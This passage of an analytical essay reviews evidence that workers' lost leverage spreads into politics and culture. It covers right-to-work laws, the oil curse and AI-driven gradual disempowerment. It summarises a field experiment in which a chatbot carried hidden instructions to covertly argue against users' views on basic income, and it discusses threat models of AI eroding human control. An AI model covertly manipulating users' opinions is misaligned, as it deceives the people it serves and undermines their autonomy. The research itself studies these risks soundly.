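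The least exposed districts lay mostly in the east, where much else differed. The results hold when the analysis controls for membership of Prussia or compares places within the same medieval borders, but Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, give more weight to politics before the plague. They find that cities in eastern and western Germany had developed similarly until then, even though the west was politically more fragmented. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to the west, and self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the divergence to the regions' different politics. If they are right, politics partly determined how the loss of workers affected the economy, so the influence did not run only from labour to politics.

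The political differences were also still there in 1871, although the wage advantage had disappeared by about 1600. Hysteresis would produce this pattern, but so would continuing pressure on politics if land had stayed in more hands in some regions than in others.

The plague increased workers' bargaining power, whereas the worry about gradual disempowerment is that they will lose it. We can infer the effect of losing bargaining power from the effect of gaining it only if the link works equally well in both directions. With hysteresis it doesn't, so the better this case fits the theory of tipping, the less we can learn from it about how rights would end.

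### Weaker unions and American elections

Labour lost leverage under American right-to-work laws, which allow employees in a unionised workplace to stop paying the union while it continues to represent them. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, studied the laws' effect on elections from 1980 to 2016. Seven states introduced such a law in that period: Texas, Idaho, Oklahoma, Indiana, Michigan, Wisconsin and West Virginia.

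States with and without these laws differ in many ways, so Feigenbaum and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, using about 200 counties in nearly 400 pairs. For example, the Democratic vote share might fall from 48% to 43% in a county whose state has just passed a law, and from 49% to 47.5% in the county across the border. The law's estimated effect would be the difference between the 5-point and 1.5-point losses, which is a loss of 3.5 points. They found the same average loss in presidential elections. Turnout fell by about 2 points.

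The main risk with this method is that the counties were already diverging or that the same legislatures passed other laws that hurt Democrats. Feigenbaum and colleagues found no sign of earlier divergence in votes, turnout or economic conditions. The estimated loss of votes hardly changed when they controlled for strict voter identification laws or left out any one of the seven states. The effect on turnout was less certain in some of these checks.

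They also looked for the mechanism by comparing whole states, a less reliable method. After a law passed, workers outside professional and managerial jobs were 11 percentage points less likely to report that anyone had talked to them about registering or voting. Professionals and managers reported no clear change. The unions' share of campaign contributions fell, fewer people from working-class backgrounds served in legislatures, and state policy became more conservative.

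This is the best evidence that politics changes when workers lose leverage. But the only changes were that one party lost ground and participation fell slightly, and elections continued. A law that makes unions poorer is also a much milder shock than employers no longer needing workers at all.

The link also runs in the other direction, because legislatures pass these laws. Several states passed them after Republicans gained full control in 2010 or later. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimate that Democrats held 5 to 11 percentage points fewer seats in state legislatures after the laws passed, which makes further laws against unions more likely. This loop reinforces itself, but so far it has not been strong enough to make the result permanent. Missouri's voters overturned their state's law in a referendum, and Michigan's legislature repealed its law in 2023 after Democrats had won control.

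Makridis (2020) found that right-to-work laws improved workers' well-being, mainly among union workers, and confirmed the results by comparing areas on either side of state borders. Makridis suggests that unions had to provide better services once they could no longer rely on compulsory payments.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that unions moved money and staff from politics to recruiting and keeping members. Members could therefore have received more from their unions while the unions did less to turn out voters. The same law strengthened the position of individual members and weakened their collective influence, so a single measure of labour's leverage would hide these opposing effects. This loss of influence also did not show up as discontent, at least in this measure of well-being. However, well-being is only a small part of culture, and Makridis's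 result does not show how economic losses affect trust or support for democracy.

### Governments that need fewer taxes

Workers also have leverage because governments depend on their taxes. Enough oil revenue can remove much of that dependence by letting a ruler keep taxes low and still pay supporters. In the long dispute about the "resource curse", researchers disagree about whether this harms democracy.

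Ross's (2013) literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had argued that such findings confuse the effect of oil with other differences between countries. A country may have been poor and autocratic long before anyone found oil there. They therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800 for some variables, to test whether each became less democratic as its resource income grew. They saw that pattern in only eight of 53 countries that relied on resources. The relation was reversed in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

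Andersen and Ross replied with the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They point out that no country produced significant amounts of oil before 1918, and that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated its contracts. According to one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil harms democracy by giving rulers money, it should have had little effect before these changes and a clear one afterwards.

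The data largely fit this expectation. From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for counting a country as a producer from $100 to $500 of oil income per person, non-producers became democratic five times as often as producers.

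They also object that Haber and Menaldo compared oil countries mainly with their own past. Many oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. So oil may well have slowed democratization even in countries that became more democratic. However, Haber and Menaldo's statistical models for all countries include those without oil, so this objection applies to only part of their work and is weaker than the argument about the change around 1980.

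The size of the effect is less clear. Andersen and Ross estimate that an additional $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's score on a 0-to-100 democracy scale by about one point over five years if the effect begins in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins in 1984. They consider both figures too low because their model assumes that oil affects democracies and autocracies alike. A later reanalysis that fills in missing data instead of dropping incomplete cases challenges Haber and Menaldo's conclusion, but another set of long-run estimates shows no robust effect on political rights or civil liberties. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier.

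Researchers agree more on the narrower claim that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see substantial evidence for this claim but no consensus that a political resource curse exists. Some researchers whom Brooks and Kurtz cite go further and argue that oil stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has.

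These two views describe different effects in the standard tipping equation. If oil undermines democracy, it acts as forcing and pushes every country towards autocracy. If it stabilises any government, it strengthens the self-reinforcing term, which raises the thresholds in both directions. Making that term 20% stronger raises the threshold for leaving either state from 0.385 to about 0.51, so it would be harder both to democratise an autocracy and to overthrow a democracy. If a democratic government came to depend less on its workers' taxes, the first view implies that democracy there would be at risk, while the second implies that it would be somewhat protected.

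Guyana, which began producing oil only in 2019 and is now a major producer, is a current test of these views. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed the country's politics in the way the resource curse would suggest. This is some evidence against a rapid effect, but political institutions may respond much more slowly.

Oil states are an imperfect comparison. The strongest evidence concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic, and it offers little information about democracies whose citizens lost rights they already had. Oil revenue also replaces citizens' taxes but not their work, since rulers still need soldiers, police officers and clerks.

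### Thresholds or proportional effects

All these links could exist without any threshold. If effects were purely proportional, weaker labour would lead to somewhat weaker rights, and restoring labour would restore them. The estimates from Germany and the United States are averages, so they can't distinguish a proportional response from a threshold response. A mean loss of 3.5 points could come from every county losing 3.5 points, or from one county in ten losing 35 points and the rest losing none. Only the second pattern would suggest that some counties had crossed a threshold.

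The right-to-work study offers a limited test of whether the effect depends on crossing a threshold. In the decade before each state's law, union membership ranged from nearly 20% of workers in Michigan to less than 10% in Texas and Oklahoma. If the threshold lay somewhere in that range, one or two states should account for most of the effect. Leaving out each state in turn made no clear difference, so the effect looks more like a roughly proportional one. With only seven states, however, this test could detect only a very large difference between them.

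Andersen and Ross come closest to claiming a threshold. They suspect that the finances of oil-producing autocracies passed a critical point in the mid to late 1970s, after which these governments could withstand the following decade's wave of democratisation, but they say they cannot prove this without better data on nationalisation. They found that the relation between oil and democracy changed around one date for all countries together. A revenue threshold would instead change it at different dates in different countries, as each government's income passed the critical level.

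Elections turn gradual changes into abrupt ones. In 2016, the Democratic candidate, Hillary Clinton, lost Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. If the laws reduced her support throughout both states by 3.5 points, the average effect in the border counties, she would have won both states without them. A small, proportional effect can therefore change who governs. This is not tipping in the model's sense, because a similar shift in the other direction would reverse the result at the next election. It could lead to tipping if the winners used their power to make it harder for their opponents to win the next election.

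*Negative social tipping dynamics resulting from and reinforcing Earth system destabilization* (Spaiser, Juhola and colleagues, 2024) is a broader review of tipping in society. It defines tipping much as the standard model does, and discusses five processes that climate change might set off: anomie (a breakdown of norms, trust and social ties), radicalisation and polarisation, displacement, conflict, and financial destabilisation. According to the review, these processes can also set off one another. For instance, displacement can scatter a community and so contribute to anomie.

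Spaiser and colleagues give often vivid evidence for the individual processes. For example, survivors of the fire that destroyed the Californian town of Paradise in 2018 described overwhelmed authorities and drivers who no longer followed traffic rules. But a breakdown of rules during an emergency is not yet a stable new state. Spaiser and colleagues acknowledge that no one has studied tipping in anomie directly, and they rely on findings that mental distress, distrust and deviant behaviour can spread from person to person. Such contagion is relevant because it is a self-reinforcing feedback, but a habit can spread through a population and fade again without crossing any threshold. The evidence for polarisation is somewhat better, because they cite research describing both how polarisation accelerates near a critical point and how it is difficult to reverse. They present the review as a first,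 exploratory attempt, and it is more useful as a list of links to test than as evidence of cascades.

In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit warned that researchers were overusing the term "tipping point", applying it to many kinds of social change without showing that they had the defining features of tipping. Her objection also applies to claims that changes in labour cascade into politics. A finding that weaker unions lower turnout is evidence of a link, but someone who calls the result a tipping point also has to show that the change speeds itself up and persists when unions recover.

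Persistence is the easier of the two to test, because states sometimes repeal right-to-work laws. Michigan's repeal took effect in 2024, while neighbouring Ohio never had such a law. If turnout and the Democratic vote in Michigan's border counties recover relative to the adjacent Ohio counties by about as much as they fell, as unions regain members, there was no hysteresis. If unions recover but the votes do not, that would be the first good sign of hysteresis in this setting.

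## How AI could carry a loss of labour's leverage into politics and culture

In the historical cases, rulers and employers still needed people's work, though sometimes less of it than before. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI removed that need, people could gradually be disempowered, perhaps permanently, even without any AI system trying to seize power.

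### Why it matters to be needed

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is a side effect of people being needed. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. This side effect may do more for people than voting does, but it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

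Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on wages gains by educating its citizens and keeping them productive. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd depends on soldiers who come from the same population and may refuse. AI could make governments less dependent on taxes on wages if most tax came from the profits of AI companies, and less dependent on soldiers' cooperation if machines did the work of police and soldiers. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens could not use them without its help.

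The argument about culture comes from evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy people to spread it. Culture's dependence on people to spread it has little to do with jobs, so people could lose control of culture even if workers kept all their leverage.

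However, being needed does not always give people rights. Slave owners and feudal landlords needed labour badly and obtained it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work, which takes laws and organisations as well as scarce labour. Kulveit and colleagues also make a narrower claim that survives this objection. Even the worst governments of the past relied on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. Relying on people may therefore limit how badly a government can treat them. But a government can stay within that limit and still be far from democratic, so the argument gives better grounds for fearing an extreme outcome than for thinking that free elections depend on labour's leverage.

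### Three claims about how the domains interact

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why these checks between domains may fail.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that domains influence each other whether or not this serves human interests. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to sway both legislation and public attitudes. The plain link of the standard model has the same property, because it turns from a protection into a danger when the driver tips. This property shows that a link can carry harm, but not that it will carry more harm than help. To support that stronger claim, they point to incentives. A company that profits by replacing workers has a reason to spend part of the profit on lobbying for laws that let it replace more of them.

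They also argue that using one domain to correct another shifts the burden to the domain making the correction. Suppose automation destroys most wages and the government replaces them with cash payments. People still have an income, but the government no longer depends on their taxes, and it can threaten to stop the payments. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the government would make it more vulnerable to anything that distorts voters' opinions. Likewise, in the interlinked power grids described earlier, a grid that takes over another's load moves closer to its own limit.

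How serious this is depends on whether people who live on public money lose their political influence. Many pensioners live largely on such money, and politicians court their votes. But their governments still depend on other people's work, so the example may not hold if hardly anyone works. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, prefers full employment to cash payments. He wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, partly because a tight job market gives workers options (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Such jobs would preserve more of labour's leverage than cash payments would, because the public would notice if nurses or teachers went on strike.

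Finally, similar incentives encourage the use of AI in the economy, politics and culture, so its use can spread across all three without anyone planning it. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to faster competitors, and states that rely on human soldiers and officials may fall behind their rivals. Individuals may turn to AI companions for more patience than most friends can offer.

### Six links with uncertain signs

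In an appendix, Kulveit and colleagues describe all six directed links among the three domains, but they do not say whether each is destabilising or stabilising on balance. For each link, the table below gives one destabilising and one stabilising path. The economy tips when workers lose their leverage, the state tips when political rights no longer constrain the government, and culture tips when AI systems largely determine which ideas and works spread. The destabilising paths mostly follow Kulveit and colleagues. The stabilising paths are conjectures, some of which draw on *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique from the social sciences.

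| Link | Destabilising path | Stabilising path |
|---|---|---|
| Economy to state | A government that taxes AI profits instead of wages loses less by ignoring voters | Job losses provoke voters to demand limits on automation |
| Economy to culture | AI companies buy media outlets, and human writers can no longer earn a living | People who have lost jobs to AI reject what it produces and support human artists |
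| State to economy | A government that no longer answers to voters bans strikes | A ruler who fears unrest orders companies to keep their staff |
| State to culture | The government floods schools and media with AI-made propaganda | Heavy-handed control drives people to seek out independent voices |
| Culture to state | AI-made content divides voters until they cannot agree on what the government has done | Alarm about AI-made content grows into a movement for stronger democratic control |
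| Culture to economy | People come to prefer AI teachers and therapists, so demand for human ones falls | Customers pay more for human work, and a stigma makes it harder for AI companies to recruit |

Both paths of a link can operate in the same country at different speeds. Job losses can anger voters within months, while a tax system may take decades to shift from wages to profits. The link from the economy to the state could therefore be stabilising at first and destabilising later, much as West Antarctic meltwater can protect or endanger the Atlantic circulation depending on when it arrives. If elections were held every four years, voters would have several chances to act before the government stopped needing their taxes.

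Some stabilising paths protect very little. If a ruler orders companies to keep their staff, people stay employed, but they have hardly any leverage because their jobs depend on the ruler. The stigma on AI companies may also become less effective, since a company whose own systems do most of its research needs to recruit fewer people.

A cascade that starts with labour requires at least one of the economy's two links, to politics and to culture, to be destabilising on balance. Kulveit and colleagues show that each link exists and could carry harm, but they do not estimate its sign or strength.

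### Telling a cascade from a common driver

In the argument about similar incentives, AI is a common driver that tips the economy, the state and culture separately, rather than through a cascade. If a government automates its police because a rival state has done so, citizens may lose their rights whether or not employers still need them. Kulveit and colleagues do not need to distinguish a cascade from a common driver, because either would leave people without influence. But the difference matters for prevention. Protecting labour's leverage would help to protect political rights in a cascade, but under a common driver those rights would need their own protection, such as a limit on automated policing.

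The order of events would not settle the question, for the reasons given in the first section. Cases in which AI affects one domain much more than another would be more informative:

| Situation | Expected if the loss spreads from labour | Expected if AI is only a common driver |
|---|---|---|
| Companies automate widely, but police, courts and administration remain human | Rights weaken | Rights hold |
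| The state automates its police and administration, but employers still compete for workers | Rights hold | Rights weaken |
| Workers lose leverage for reasons unrelated to AI | Rights weaken | Rights hold |

American right-to-work laws are a mild example of the last situation. The balance between parties changed, but elections continued. Jedlička gives some reason to expect suitable cases of the other two, because the United States, the European Union and China have very different institutions and are likely to adopt AI at different speeds. But a country that keeps its police human may do so because its citizens care more about their rights, and those rights would then be safer anyway. A limit imposed from outside, such as by an international court, would allow a fairer comparison.

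Researchers could also test whether the danger lies in governments no longer needing taxes from wages. If so, rights should weaken most where that revenue has fallen most, even among countries with equal job losses. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking AI's role in lobbying. The lobbying figures would be especially useful because lobbying is one way economic power becomes political power.

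The two explanations can both be true, in which case rights would weaken somewhat in a country that automated only its companies, and more in one that also automated its police.

### Slow drift or sudden collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that could proceed without any crisis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead describes how many smaller harms could weaken institutions until a modest shock sets off a chain of failures from which civilisation does not recover. These harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, the erosion of trust and the displacement of workers, so the loss of labour's leverage is only one of several ways institutions could be weakened.

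In the landscape picture, the drift is a slow tilt that eventually removes the valley. In Kasirzadeh's account, the tilt only brings the ball closer to the ridge, and a shock pushes it over. Before a collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh fears, people should see their country take longer to recover from each successive crisis. During the drift, they might instead see rapid growth, falling crime and better public services, while fewer and fewer decisions depended on what they wanted.

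Neither work shows that these processes have thresholds. Kasirzadeh leaves the evaluation of critical thresholds to other research, and Kulveit and colleagues list where tipping points lie among the open questions. It therefore remains a conjecture that people would lose influence abruptly, or that regaining it would be much harder than keeping it.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička objects that both accounts contain only feedbacks that make matters worse. People are onlookers in both, although earlier technological upheavals provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better placed to organise than either group. In 2023, for instance, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use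 of AI.

The objection is powerful because people can resist before the damage occurs. They act on what they believe is happening, so it may matter less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whether the public blames AI for it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development. If a forecast of disempowerment were widely believed, the reaction to it could then keep it from coming true. In the model's terms, this reaction would be a stabilising influence that begins before the first subsystem tips, and a model without it would overstate the danger. Jedlička argues that events could take many paths, including regulation, revolt and repression, and that a smooth slide into disempowerment is one of the less likely ones, but does not conclude that people will win.

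Kulveit and colleagues consider checks and balances, though they argue that these can fail, so the criticism that the accounts contain only harmful feedbacks is slightly too strong. But they say little about organised conflict, and they rely largely on AI-equipped security forces to explain why a revolt would not succeed.

The best reply is that losing influence also destroys the means of resisting the loss. The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes this pattern in general terms. HIV attacks the immune system that should fight it, and organised crime can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. The essay distinguishes the capacities to understand a threat, act on it and coordinate with others. AI could weaken each. Strikes work only if employers need the strikers, and protests are far more dangerous if the police never refuse an order. The essay also notes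 that the point of no return usually comes while the victim still has considerable power.

A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree. Let L be the share of leverage that people have lost, from 0 to 1. If their anger grows in proportion to L and their power to act on it falls in proportion, the pressure they can exert is

pressure = L × (1 − L)

This pressure is 0.16 when people have lost a fifth of their leverage, peaks at 0.25 when they have lost half, and falls to 0.09 when they have lost nine tenths. Resistance is then strongest during the transition and fades afterwards, so it protects people only if they use that period to win something lasting, such as a constitutional right. But if people react fully to losses they only expect, anger is at its maximum from the start and the pressure is 1 − L, which is greatest before any leverage has been lost. Nobody has measured either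 quantity, so the formula only illustrates how the timing of resistance could depend on whether people respond to forecasts or to experience.

History offers some support for both sides. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. People may also have little reason to protest if they live comfortably on investments or public payments while their influence declines, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A country that limited AI could fall behind less cautious rivals, though this depends on how large an advantage AI gives and whether rivals could use it to force a change of policy.

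On balance, the critique is a good reason to reject the idea that a loss of labour's leverage would spread to politics almost automatically. It is less reassuring about a fast transition. If leverage disappeared within a few years, people might not have enough time to organise between becoming angry and losing their power.

### Culture as the starting point

People will also resist only if they see what is happening as a loss. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the spiral begins in culture for this reason. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what they want, so if AI changes their culture, they may welcome the result. According to Sahoo, a distorted culture then produces distorted politics, which produces poor economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption and distorts culture further.

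This one-way ring reverses the direction of influence that matters most for labour and rights, and labour's leverage would be among the last things lost. If Sahoo is right, culture also affects the other links, because nearly every stabilising path in the table depends on people being alarmed or angry, and a public that had come to like AI government would not need to be suppressed.

The evidence for this order is thin. Sahoo treats it as established that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but offers little evidence. The idea that cultural change goes unnoticed is also hard to test, because people whose values have changed will not report a loss. Researchers could get around this by comparing people's present values with the values they reported years earlier, or by comparing heavy users of AI with similar people who hardly use it.

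A field experiment tested one narrower possibility, that a company could secretly steer its users' opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

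| Treatment | Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points |

Covert persuasion had little effect largely because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had talked with the chatbot about basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the group still never discussed basic income with it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. So part of the difference must also come from the subtlety of the persuasion or the small number of conversations.

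Basic income is a good subject for studying cascades. Several AI developers are associated with the policy, and a company that persuaded its users to accept payments in place of work would be using economic power to change culture and, through culture, the state. The experiment suggests that a chatbot could not easily persuade users this way in secret. Open persuasion works far better, but Velez and colleagues expect it to be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

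This result does not count against Sahoo's broader claim. Both groups used a chatbot for months, so the comparison cannot detect a change that affects everyone who uses one. Eight weeks is also short, and a chatbot that tries to slip in an argument about one policy is very different from an AI companion that replaces friends. The large effect of a single open conversation is still concerning, because it would matter far more if people regularly discussed politics with AI.

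### American jobs and wages in late 2026

Economic loss can be hard to recognise, as recent figures from the United States show, although Sahoo regards it as easy to notice. Unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, yet the country had about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Irwin and Brown summarise. White-collar employment has fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

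The study attributes the gap to people employers never hired rather than people they dismissed. This may help explain why unemployment is so low, since a graduate who settles for a job in a shop does not count as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption (2026)*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to find work at first and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Slow hiring also produces fewer protests than mass layoffs would, because the people affected share no employer and may not know they have missed anything.

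AI is only one possible cause. The Burning Glass researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The timing partly supports these other explanations. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) puts the peak of employment in the main white-collar sectors at November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was well before employers could have used it to replace many people. But the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general rise in interest rates doesn't explain that difference very well.

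Workers' share of income has also fallen to a record low. It was 52.8% of business output outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is likely to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of around 60% for the past century comes from a different data set, so comparing it with 49.6% would greatly exaggerate the decline.

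Workers have lost ground on pay, but this could have happened without any automation, and the record low in their share of income does not show that employers have stopped needing them. Total hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the second quarter, and output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, quotes the economist Gregory Daco's view that the recent productivity gains predate AI. Much of the latest decline in workers' share seems to have come from prices, because consumer prices rose by nearly 4% over the year while labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4%.

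A falling share of income is also an imperfect measure of leverage, which depends on how much damage people could do by refusing to work. The white-collar sectors that Axios describes produce more than 40% of national output with about 20% of the workforce, and their output has kept growing while their employment shrank. As long as the remaining employees are indispensable, each can halt more production than before. That leverage would disappear once AI could do the rest of their work.

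Wages may therefore give little warning. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until none are left for people. In the model, wages rise for much of the transition, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like this, low unemployment and good pay would not show that labour's leverage was safe, nor would the weak hiring of 2026 show that it was about to collapse.

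## Simulations of AI-driven cascades and their assumptions

Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly in words, which leaves open how strong the links between domains would have to be and how quickly people would lose influence. Several papers from 2026 use equations instead. The one with the most specific dates describes a cascade across the economy, the state and culture, but simulates only one declining quantity.

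### A single measure of human capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems which select information for the attention it attracts will push governments towards visible crises. Institutions then spend their money and staff on emergencies, lose the experts who could have prevented the next one, and leave more decisions to AI because human deliberation seems slow. The paper's appendix expresses this in two equations:

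C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − αu(t))

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

C is human capacity, the ability of institutions to contest and change what AI systems recommend. D is the share of decisions about resources that involve no human deliberation. S measures how strongly AI amplifies attention-grabbing events, and delegation grows when S rises or C falls. u is 1 in years when capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The yearly loss from delegation, δ, is 0.08, and the yearly loss from disuse, α, is 0.09.

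In the simulations, capacity reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as public registers for challenging AI decisions. Sahoo concludes that such safeguards delay the outcome but do not change it.

The first equation guarantees that outcome. It has no term that can raise C, so capacity falls in every year in which institutions delegate anything. Sahoo describes a second possible outcome, in which people keep delegation in check, but the equations allow it only if delegation is exactly zero. Sahoo also tried slower and faster rates of loss, which moved the point of no return to between 8 and 50 years but left the endpoint unchanged. Sahoo took this as a sign of robustness, although no other endpoint was possible without a growth term. The paper's most ambitious reforms are supposed to let capacity recover, but the published equation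 does not allow that either.

The dates are also hard to check, because Sahoo gives no formula for f and no value for the point of no return. The following table shows how long C would take to fall to a tenth of its original level, a value chosen only for illustration:

| Assumption | Years |
|---|---|
| Full delegation, with loss from disuse | about 12 |
| Full delegation, no loss from disuse | about 28 |
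| Half of decisions delegated, no loss from disuse | about 56 |
| Delegation falls in proportion to capacity, no loss from disuse | about 110 |
| Full delegation with loss from disuse, but institutions rebuild 2% of the missing capacity each year | never |

The fourth row makes the link from capacity to delegation stabilising, so institutions delegate less as they notice their own decline. The last row matters more, because even very slow rebuilding makes capacity level off at 10.5%. Whether there is a point of no return therefore depends on rebuilding, a term that Sahoo left out.

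Sahoo chose δ and α from ranges in other studies and did not estimate them from data on AI and government. For δ, the sources include a reported loss of about 8% a year after the privatisation of British prisons. Other sources report that people's ability to correct AI decisions falls by 10 to 15% a month, which Sahoo treats as support for a yearly rate of 10 to 15%. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year. One source for α is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which seems at odds with the claim that skills decay.

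Sahoo's test on the American federal budget is no stronger. Adjusted for inflation, spending on prevention, such as long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, because the government spends trillions. The figures also measure only budgets, and most of the period came before governments could have delegated much to AI.

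The links between domains appear only in the text. Companies pay for campaigns and control media, regulation determines which industries are profitable, and culture shapes both demand and what is politically feasible. People who earn less also fund fewer newspapers, think tanks and universities. The equations have no variables for the economy, the state or culture, so removing these links would not change the simulated dates. The figure of 15 to 20 years is therefore not an estimate of how fast a cascade would spread.

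### Skills lost through delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask a narrower question: when do people who hand tasks to AI lose the ability to do them? Their model has two variables, human capability H and the share of tasks delegated D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + pD]

People learn at a rate α, but only from tasks they still do themselves, and faster if they already have some skill. They forget at a rate β as they delegate. A small constant, ε = 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning again. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. Delegation grows when the AI is better than the person, and social pressure, p, adds to it as others delegate.

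If K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. People either keep all their capability and delegate nothing, or lose it all and delegate everything. A ridge separates the two, as in the standard tipping model. If α equals β and γ equals p, the balance point on the ridge is at H = 0.72 and D = 0.22 when K is 0.5. When K is 0.85, it is at H = 0.92 and D = 0.07, so a much smaller lapse in practice is enough to cross the ridge. At K = 1, the outcome in which people keep their capability disappears.

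Park and colleagues report a critical AI capability (K) of about 0.85, based on a simulation of 100 people with random fluctuations. The people's average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Changing the rates of learning and forgetting, the social pressure or the range of tasks moved the critical value only between about 0.82 and 0.92. However, the simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8. In a system with two stable outcomes, the starting point affects which one occurs, so a more skilled population would probably have a higher critical value.

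Park and colleagues also fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, using 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation. Scores fell more steeply in countries where more people used the internet, such as Finland and Sweden.

This is only a partial test. Internet use stood in for delegation, so the fit did not use the second equation, without which the model has no feedback loop or critical value. The fitted equation also needs a starting score for each country. If those scores came from the data, much of the fit would reflect lasting differences between countries. The average score of OECD countries fell by 28 points, 17 of them after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the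 threshold.

They also overstate how permanent the loss is. According to the paper's supplement, recovering from zero to half of full capability without AI takes about 2,000 time units, but its own equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up once people have regained some skill. If a unit is a month, 92 units is less than eight years.

The result depends strongly on how much people delegate. At K = 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised average capability from 0.16 to 0.31. Such a requirement would weaken the effect of AI's capability on delegation without making AI less capable.

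The model contains one feedback loop and no cascade across domains. Park and colleagues leave the connection to wages and inequality to later work. One could add a link from skills to labour's leverage, since people who can no longer do a job cannot threaten to withhold their work, but the strength of that link would also be unknown.

### Automation, revolt and repression

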